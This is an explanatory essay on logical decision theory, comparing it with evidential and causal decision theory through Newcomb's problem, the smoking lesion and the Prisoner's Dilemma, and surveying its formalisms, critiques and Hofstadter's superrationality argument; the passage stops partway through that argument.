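# Logical decision theory on coordination, commitment and superrationality

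## The problems that divide theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a recent and disputed family of theories. It differs from older theories mainly when someone else can predict the agent or reasons in the same way. Its defenders claim that agents who follow it will cooperate with similar agents, keep useful commitments without contracts, and resist threats. To judge these claims, a reader needs to understand the standard theory of choice, the two versions of it that LDT's proponents want to replace, and the puzzles on which those versions disagree.

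### Expected utility, acts and policies

An agent chooses among several acts without knowing which of several states the world is in, and the act and the state together determine the outcome. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates where these numbers come from with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which she finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is three-quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The scale measures only her own preferences, which can include concern for other people, and comparing it with another person's scale requires further assumptions.

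The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. On the orthodox view, a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.

An agent can sometimes seem to choose without calculating expected utility. One act dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every possible state, so it looks like the better choice however likely the states are. But this inference requires the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever act the agent takes. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather not have studied. Not studying is dominant, but her argument is bad because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies.

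A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, while "take an umbrella" is an act. The distinction usually makes no difference, because an agent who picks the best act after each observation also ends up with the best policy. It can matter when other people can work out what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen, because the agent can then gain or lose from a rule it never has to act on.

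### Evidence and causes

To compute an expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each state given the act, and "given" has two readings. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates them with two standard examples, "If Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" and "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept the first sentence, but most people doubt the second. To evaluate the first, we suppose we have learned that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy and revise our beliefs to fit. To evaluate the second, we hold the past fixed up to the shooting, change that one event and work out what would have followed.

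Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first reading. In the notation of Levinstein and Soares (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, slightly simplified, an agent who follows EDT picks the act *a* that maximizes

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of a state on learning that one has done *a*, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome. The best act is the one that would be the best news.

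Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second reading:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It stands for an intervention that sets the act to *a* and changes the probabilities only of what the act causes. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) expresses the idea without the notation, saying that an agent should do what causally promotes good outcomes, even if doing it is a sign of bad outcomes that it does not cause.

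In most decisions, the two formulas recommend the same act, because the act is evidence only for what it causes.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has made her prediction and gone. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

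| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility, and suppose that the predictor is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both. For an agent who follows EDT, taking only box B is 99% evidence that the box is full, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is 99% evidence that box B is empty, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes only box B, and with these payoffs she would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

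An agent who follows CDT reasons from the fact that her choice cannot change what is already in the box. If *p* is her probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, as in the dominance argument, so she takes both boxes. Arbital points out that her forecast is odd. If she sets *p* at 2/3 because two-thirds of people one-box, she expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes, but she will almost certainly get $1,000.

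In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so rational, why ain't you rich?" James Joyce gave the standard answer in a 1999 book, in a passage that Arbital quotes. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were the type of person who refuses the $1,000, since the predictor would then have given her a million. But she is wishing for better options, and it does not follow that she should refuse the $1,000 given the options she has.

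Two-boxers often add that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody can always rig a problem to reward a bad theory. For example, a predictor might enrich only people who decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like that. She responds to what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

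This answers the charge of rigging, but it doesn't answer Rachel's own point. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Almost all one-boxers there leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but the essay maintains that two-boxing is still the rational thing to do. The two sides agree about the money. They disagree about whether a theory of rationality should grade an act by what it adds to circumstances already in place, or grade a way of behaving by how well people who behave that way fare.

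### Why one-boxers do not all settle for EDT

EDT one-boxes, but it runs into trouble with a second puzzle, the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, some people have a lesion in their arteries that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get lung cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

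An agent who follows CDT smokes, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. One who follows EDT abstains, because learning that she had smoked would be bad news about her arteries. Most decision theorists find abstaining for this reason absurd, and David Lewis called it "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of EDT have replied that a reflective agent will already have noticed her urge to smoke, so she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT refined in this way permits smoking, but the same refinement leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

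Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early advocates of CDT, argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently both smoke and take one box. LDT's proponents want a single rule that does both.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma raises a difficulty similar to Newcomb's problem without relying on a predictor, which a reader might reasonably find too strange to matter much. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a version in which two bank robbers sit in separate cells, each facing a year in prison. Each may betray the other ("defect") or stay silent ("cooperate"). Defecting takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. If utility is three minus the number of years served, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first in each pair.

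| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates for player 1 and, since the game is symmetric, for player 2 as well. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

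Game theorists express the result using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, a player who switches alone to defection goes from 2 to 3, so it is not an equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomize, and mutual defection is the only one in this game.

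The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern the robbers have for each other. If that concern were strong enough to change the ranking of outcomes, the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the game does not guarantee cooperation. Suppose that the same two players both know they will meet exactly a hundred times. In the last round they both defect, because there is no future cooperation to protect. In round ninety-nine they know that they will both defect next time whatever happens, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on the strong premise that each player is certain of the other's rationality, and of the other's certainty in turn.

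Much depends on the phrase "changing only his own", which holds the other player's move fixed while one's own varies, as CDT does with the contents of box B. In 1979 Lewis showed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who reason identically has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation corresponding to the million. Douglas Hofstadter rejected the assumption that the other player's choice is fixed and proposed that such players should cooperate, which he called superrationality.

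### Promises, threats and the need to be bound

Standard theory also has trouble with promises. Suppose a borrower can turn a $100 loan into $150 and promises to repay $120. The lender would gain $20 and the borrower $30. Once the borrower has the $150, though, repaying would cost him $120 and gain him nothing. If he cares only about money and would face no legal or reputational penalty, he keeps it all. The lender can foresee this, so she doesn't lend, and the borrower misses out on $30 because he would be free to cheat.

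Threats fail in the same way. Workers who threaten a ruinous strike would suffer from it too, so if the employer refuses to give way, striking may be their worst remaining option. An employer who sees this can ignore the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some of his own options. For example, a borrower puts up collateral, or a general burns the bridge behind his army so that the enemy can see it will not retreat. Economists have since taken for granted that when carrying out a promise or threat would hurt the agent who made it, the agent needs either a means of precommitment like these or a usefully irrational character to make it credible.

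Agents who follow CDT can also use these devices in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent two binding commitments in advance. The first would bind her to take one box, and would take effect before the predictor makes a prediction. She accepts it because being bound will cause the predictor to fill the box. The second would bind her never to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She declines it because not smoking would not lower her risk of cancer. So by CDT's own standards the two problems differ in some way that matters, even though an agent who follows CDT treats them alike at the moment of choice. One might naturally think that a better theory would have her take one box without being bound.

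### Where the theory and its names come from

That idea is older than LDT. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 that an agent should choose among whole courses of conduct and then stick to her choice. Gary Drescher defended one-boxing in his book *Good and Real* (2006), arguing that a choice can matter to things it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares name both men as forerunners, along with Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham.

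LDT developed on LessWrong, a discussion forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. In August of that year, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm and to consider the consequences, anywhere in the world, of returning one output instead of another. His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by the beliefs it held before an observation, instead of revising those beliefs and then choosing. Dai's first version compared single outputs, and according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* he moved to comparing whole policies in February 2010.

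Yudkowsky had been working on his own theory. Within a week of Dai's post, he summarized it on the forum in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the full account and extends CDT's causal diagrams to represent computations, including the agent's own. He reports that the theory leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the causal answer in a problem like the smoking lesion, and mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The name "timeless" fits because the agent decides the result of a computation, which has no date, just as the sum of two numbers has none.

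Yudkowsky's employer, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, continued the work because its researchers wanted to know how an ideal artificial agent should decide. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) singled out two recent insights, policy selection and logical counterfactuals, as the way forward. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

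The name "logical decision theory" comes from Arbital, an explanatory website whose pages LessWrong has since taken over. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* applies it to any method of choice built on some variant of the idea that an agent determines the logical output of its decision algorithm. The family includes timeless and updateless decision theory, as well as functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017 and named after the mathematical function that, on their view, every decision computes. Their paper is the fullest published statement of the approach. Levinstein and Soares argued for FDT to philosophers in an article later published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The family remains a minority position, and Arbital describes it as a new challenger to CDT that most people have never heard of.

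The versions of logical decision theory differ in detail, but they share the central claim that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm is run or predicted.

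## How the theory computes a choice

An agent who treats her choice as setting the output of her own algorithm has to work out what the world would be like under each possible output. LDT's formula represents this step with a single symbol, and the theory's supporters have two partial methods for carrying it out. Many critics doubt that the symbol has a definite meaning.

### The formula

Arbital gives the most general version of the rule. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

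Q(s) = [ argmax over π in Π of Σ U(o) × P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) ] (s)

- Q is the agent's decision algorithm, meaning the whole calculation she is now running.
- s is what she has observed.
- Π is the set of policies open to her, and π is one of them.
- o is a possible outcome, U(o) is its utility, and Σ adds up over all the outcomes.
- "argmax" picks out the policy that makes the sum largest.
- ⌜Q = π⌝ is the proposition that, as a matter of logic, the output of Q is π.
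- P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) is the probability of the outcome o on the supposition that this proposition is true.

For each policy, the agent supposes that her algorithm outputs it, estimates how likely each outcome would then be, and averages the outcomes' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. She then takes the action that the policy with the highest average prescribes for her observation s. The rule is updateless because she doesn't use her observation to compute the averages.

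The formula searches over policies, but otherwise differs from those of EDT and CDT only in the triangle, which replaces EDT's conditional probability and CDT's intervention on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use a simpler version that compares acts instead of policies. It evaluates each act by supposing that the algorithm produces that act when given the agent's actual beliefs and observations. They prefer the version with policies, but it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

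Q appears on both sides of the formula, so the algorithm has to refer to itself. This is harmless because an algorithm can contain a symbol for its own output before computing it. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

Supposing a different output causes more trouble, because an algorithm gives only one output on a given input. If the agent's algorithm Q in fact outputs one-boxing, then "Q outputs two-boxing" is false in the way that "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is false, and no possible world makes it true. Whenever the agent compares two options, she therefore asks what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible. The logical counterfactuals that LDT needs are counterpossibles about the agent's own algorithm.

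### Two calculators and a lesion

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither calculator has influenced the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A fault, such as a cosmic ray striking one circuit and producing a wrong answer, would weaken the link between the displays without destroying it.

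The link between two calculators would hold even if humans had built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves had built the other. It therefore doesn't depend on an ordinary common cause, such as the engineering history that calculators on Earth share.

Causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is another in Tokyo. If she had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

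In the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, the link between smoking and cancer resembles the link between the colours. The lesion's effect on cancer does not depend on a prediction of the agent's decision. An agent who follows FDT therefore uses the same probability of cancer, *p*, for each output she considers. Refraining is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes.

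Newcomb's predictor, unlike the lesion, works out what the agent will decide, using a model of the agent in the predictor's head or on a computer. If the model is good, it and the agent reach the same answer, as the two calculators do. So the agent treats the prediction as varying with her output, although she treated the lesion as fixed. The same rule can therefore recommend both smoking and taking one box.

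### Newcomb's problem in numbers

When box B is opaque, the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor has done, so each policy specifies a single act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the formula gives the following values.

| Supposition | Chance that box B is full | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Q outputs one-boxing | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Q outputs two-boxing | 0.01 | $11,000 |

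The agent takes one box. An agent who follows EDT gets the same two numbers by the same arithmetic, but she can compute both only if she is unsure what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an EDT agent who is already certain that she will take one box. Two-boxing then has a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so she cannot evaluate two-boxing. She takes one box because it is the only option she can evaluate. If she had begun certain that she would take both, she would have taken both for the same reason.

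Soares and Fallenstein show that a little uncertainty does not solve this problem. An agent might be almost sure to take the worse of two actions, and take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. If it learned that it had taken the better action, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. The better action therefore looks bad when the agent judges actions by the news they would bring. The correlation between the better action and damage is real, but it reflects what might lead the agent to take that action, while the agent wants to know what would happen if it did.

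An agent who follows FDT can be certain that she will take one box and still compare the options. When she imagines taking both, she imagines her algorithm producing a different answer, which a predictor who modelled the algorithm would also have foreseen. She never considers a case in which she takes both boxes and the prediction stays the same, so she doesn't switch to taking both even though knowing that she is a one-boxer makes her 99% sure that the box is full.

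So far, though, the 0.99 and 0.01 in the table depend on a reader's understanding of the story. The story says that the predictor models the agent, and the reader can infer that the prediction should vary with the agent's output. LDT needs a method that derives those numbers from a description of the world.

### Surgery on a graph

One method adapts Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each node has a rule for how its probabilities depend on its parents, the nodes that point to it. In an example Arbital borrows from Pearl, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet. Someone who notices the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on by hand does not. To represent turning it on, we delete the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, fix the sprinkler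 at "on", and recalculate only the nodes downstream of it, here the wet pavement. Mathematically, the probability of a complete state of the graph is the product of each node's probability given its parents, and the intervention drops the factor for the node we set.

For an agent who follows CDT, the graph of Newcomb's problem has two paths:

- predisposition → act → money
- predisposition → prediction → box B → money

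In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist treats her choice as an intervention on her act. This cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act, so her choice changes neither the prediction nor the contents of the opaque box, and she calculates that two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing.

An agent who follows FDT uses nearly the same graph, but the node at the top stands for a mathematical fact, the output of her algorithm:

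- algorithm's output → act → money
- algorithm's output → prediction → box B → money

She intervenes on the top node, first setting it to "one-box". Following the arrows down, she sets her act to one-boxing and gives the prediction a 99% chance of being "one-box". Box B then has a 99% chance of being full, so she gets $990,000 on average. She restores the graph, sets the top node to "two-box", and gets an average of $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrows run from her algorithm's output to the lesion, so the same procedure does not change her chance of cancer.

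Timeless decision theory introduced this method, which can represent every standard problem that CDT can. The method also remains well defined when the agent knows what she will do, because the intervention overrides the node's earlier probability.

The theory's results depend on the arrows in its causal graph, and the right arrows are not always obvious. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code and add a node for each agent's policy. Intervening on one of these nodes could mean altering the compiled program inside one machine, which would leave the twin unchanged, or altering how the source code compiles everywhere, which would change the twin too. The first reading gives an ordinary physical graph, with no arrow from one policy to the other.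 The second gives a graph with that arrow, which they call "logical-causal". On their definition, FDT recommends the policy with the highest expected utility under an intervention on the policy node of a logical-causal graph, without conditioning on anything the agent has observed.

MacDermott and colleagues also find that the logical arrow does not always determine the result. When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the physical and logical graphs are the same, because the predictor responds causally to the agent's policy. An agent who used the physical graph but chose a policy without updating on what she saw would also take one box. The logical arrow does affect the choice in the twin's case.

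The method requires a graph but gives no general way to construct one. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. According to Arbital, it is also unclear whether the probability rules for causal graphs can handle any logical link more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. For now, a person has to draw the arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, relying on her existing belief that the prediction depends on the output.

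### Searching for proofs

The second method, proof-based decision theory, finds the dependence by logic, without a graph. The agent and its environment are both programs, and the agent can read the code of both. For each action, the agent adds the assumption "my algorithm outputs this action" to a standard logical system and checks what it can prove about the resulting utility.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The environment's code shows that the other player runs the same program on the same input, so the agent can work out, without being told, that their choices will match. It can then prove that it gets 2 if its algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 1 if its algorithm outputs "defect", so it cooperates.

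The weakness comes from the meaning of "if" in ordinary logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The agent takes only one of its actions, so many conditionals about the other actions are true even though they sound false. This causes a problem even in a simple choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, where the agent gets whichever note it takes. Suppose the agent's program searches all proofs up to some very large length for a statement of the form "if I take the $5 note I get *x*, and if I take the $10 note I get *y*". If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

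This program takes the $5, even though it looks sensible. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 note it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 note it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the search limit.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that the $5 note pays more, and it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
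4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's logical system is strong enough to carry out this reasoning for itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

S therefore has a proof, and if the search limit is high enough, the agent finds it and rejects the $10. The proof is valid, and S is true of this agent. The proof is "spurious" because the $0 has nothing to do with what the agent would have received by taking the $10. The conditional S is true only because the agent, having proved it, rejects the $10.

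One repair adds a rule at the start of the program that makes the agent immediately take any note it can prove it will not take. Suppose S had a proof. The environment's code implies that taking the $10 note pays $10, and the agent cannot get both $0 and $10, so it could use S to prove that it does not take the $10. The new rule would then make it take the $10, and the logical system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, S has no proof, and the agent goes on to take the $10. The repair works, but it is odd, because a rational agent has no evident reason to defy predictions about itself, and the rule is there only to keep the agent from knowing too much about its own choice.

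Proof search suits agents who know each other's code, and LDT's results about programs that read one another also rely on Löb's theorem. It is much less suited to a human predictor who is usually right, because her methods are not available as source code and no proof connects them to the agent's output. Even where it applies, proof search captures the intended meaning of the triangle only some of the time, as Arbital acknowledges.

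### Writing the problem as a program

One way of stating the rule seems to avoid impossible suppositions altogether. It treats the environment as a program that takes a policy as input and returns a utility. In the twin case, the program runs the policy once to get the agent's move and again to get the twin's. In Newcomb's problem, it runs the policy once to fill the boxes and again to get the agent's choice, with a random error in the first run if the predictor is fallible. The agent tries every available policy as input and picks the one that yields the highest utility.

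No one has to imagine false arithmetic here, because running a program on a different input is ordinary. CDT's assumption corresponds to a program in which something, such as a stray cosmic ray, overwrites the agent's move after the predictor has finished. If agents could really make such interventions without the predictor foreseeing them, taking both boxes would earn more.

But the difficulty now lies in writing the program, because the programmer must decide what depends on the agent's policy. A programmer who runs the policy to produce the prediction has already assumed that the prediction depends on it. Suppose the environment contained a separate piece of code that always happened to give the same answers as the agent. The programmer would have to decide whether a new policy should replace that code too, or only the agent's own. Searching over policies does not settle this, just as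 Pearl's rules do not settle which arrows to draw in a causal graph.

### Does the operator have a definite meaning?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it's not clear how to define" the operator, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. However, they consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm gave a different output, and people seem to answer such questions fairly well.

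The comparison with mathematicians helps only up to a point. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false is exploring an open question. An agent's own output is also an open question while she is deliberating. But the agent with the two notes went wrong because of what it could prove about itself, and an agent who has already worked out that she takes one box must suppose something she knows is false when she considers taking both.

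The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* what can go wrong with such suppositions. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting everything that follows, including a contradiction. If the agent reasons in the same way, anything follows from a false claim about her algorithm. She could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

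Schwarz has a second worry about probabilities. An agent who supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. She is then certain of some statements without being certain of what they imply, which the rules of probability forbid. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares because they claim support from a theorem by Joyce that assumes the agent's probabilities stay coherent. The theorem derives the maximization of expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences. A third worry is whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when the agent imagines it giving a different answer in one problem. If they don't, she might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of some other act in another.

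In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies that most agents can avoid impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can work like "the winner of the race", which picks out different people depending on how the race goes. We can suppose that the winner is Australian without imagining that the person who in fact won has a different nationality. In the same way, an agent can suppose that her algorithm, whichever one it is, recommends taking one box. Some possible agents have such algorithms, so she is not supposing anything impossible. According to Kocurek, this reading still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent simply suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses the act.

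Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because she would also have to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function predicting as though it behaved like the other one, which again requires an impossible supposition. Their argument does not seem to work for a predictor who studies the agent. Had the agent run a different algorithm, the predictor would have studied that one, and no mathematics would have to change. The argument is stronger when the other party runs the same function by coincidence, like the alien calculator. If a human agent had run a different algorithm, an alien with the original algorithm would presumably still be running it. On Kocurek's reading, then, she seems to have no reason to cooperate with the alien, even though the theory was meant to explain, among other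 things, cooperation between agents who arrived separately at the same way of reasoning.

Kocurek accepts that his reading does not cover an agent who is certain which algorithm it runs and would remain certain whatever the algorithm recommended. People are seldom in that position, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might be. Here he thinks counterpossibles are unavoidable but manageable, and he points to several existing accounts of them. On the account he favours, an agent who supposes an impossibility temporarily reinterprets the terms she uses to state it. The theorist describing her keeps the standard meanings, so the probabilities in the theorist's description still obey the usual rules. That would answer Schwarz's second worry. Kocurek acknowledges that the account is incomplete, because the space of possible reinterpretations is vast and agents consider only a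 few of them.

### When are two algorithms the same?

Even with a perfect account of impossible suppositions, the agent would still have to know which things in the world run her algorithm. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there may be no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one doesn't and omits it wherever the ordinary one does. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, they run the same algorithm in different notation. Which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone chooses to interpret its outputs, and not only on its physical properties. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor's simulation of her.

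Defenders fairly answer this example by pointing out that a predictor who writes "deux boîtes" has made the same prediction as one who writes "two boxes", because she fills the boxes in the same way. The agent can use whichever translation matches how the payoffs work. But MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, since there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a calculation. Some part of the American economy might match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes. Defenders agree that a good account must rule this out, and some add that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs such an account anyway. Nobody has yet produced one that both sides accept.

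Another answer is that two processes are linked to the extent that learning the output of one helps the agent work out the output of the other. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that this definition turns LDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose a predictor looks only at whether people have a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. If the agent learned that her algorithm outputs one-boxing, she would become more confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full. On this definition she should take one box, and by the same reasoning she should give up smoking in the lesion problem. Counting only links between algorithms does not help, because we can add to the lesion problem an algorithm that checks for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it. So LDT's supporters need a link that is stronger than correlation but does not require the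 two algorithms to be identical, and the essay expresses doubt that there is one.

The essay also compares two predictors, one that checks for the gene and one that runs a simulation, whose predictions always agree, even when they are wrong. FDT apparently recommends two-boxing with the first and one-boxing with the second. The author thinks the method obviously cannot matter if the predictions are always the same. But a causal decision theorist is in a poor position to make this objection. Two switches might always be in the same position although only one is wired to the light, and someone who wants the light on has reason to care which one she presses. The agent wants to know what would change if her output changed, and she cannot learn that from the predictors' perfect agreement. If the simulation must match the gene whatever her algorithm outputs, a defender of FDT can say that the simulation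 does not depend on her output and that she should take both boxes in both cases.

MacAskill makes a related complaint about crude predictors. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor just asks people where they come from. She runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors are more like this one, and that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor made her prediction. LDT's supporters can reasonably accept two-boxing in this case, because every Scot finds the box full, and the Scots who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers do better on average only because a larger share of them are Scottish.

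MacAskill objects that if we gradually turned a lesion into a predictor, FDT's advice would suddenly flip at some point. A sudden change in advice is not a problem in itself, since a rational buyer also stops buying insurance at some point as its price gradually rises. But the buyer can identify what is changing and calculate where that point lies. LDT's supporters can't do this for the lesion because they have no measure of how strongly a process depends on the agent's output.

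Defenders of logical decision theory sometimes reply that CDT is unfinished too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal graph treats the agent's action as a single node, though it arises from many transistors or neurons. If some choices take more computation than others and could make the machine overheat, it is not obvious how to draw the graph. Critics answer that the two theories have different kinds of gaps. Schwarz, quoted in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, says that a causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box imagines an ordinary possible situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing, and does not have to suppose that mathematics is different. She can also often run an experiment when she is unsure about a causal arrow, but no comparable test exists for a logical arrow.

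The missing account matters least when two agents run the same code on the same input. In that case, a logical-causal graph, a proof, and a program that runs one policy twice all lead an agent to cooperate with its twin. The essay instead considers its author's brother, who is like him in some ways and unlike him in others. Most of the people anyone has to cooperate with are more like the brother than the twin, but neither the graphs nor the proofs yet provide a way to find out whether the brother's algorithm would have given a different answer if the author's had.

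## Cooperating with agents who reason alike

Identical programs can be expected to make the same choice. People are not copies of one another, so they need some other reason to expect the same choice, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rationality supplied one. He made the argument in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 and reprinted it in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), with an account of what happened when he tried it on his friends.

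### The argument for superrationality

Hofstadter's players face a Prisoner's Dilemma that they will play only once, without communicating. His argument goes as follows.

1. All the players face the same payoffs and have the same information.
2. All of them decide by reasoning alone. Each relies on the others to do so, relies on them to rely on it, and so on.
3. A valid argument compels every rational thinker. So if reasoning settles what one player should do, it settles it the same way for all of them.
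4. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect.
5. Each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
6. So each player should cooperate.

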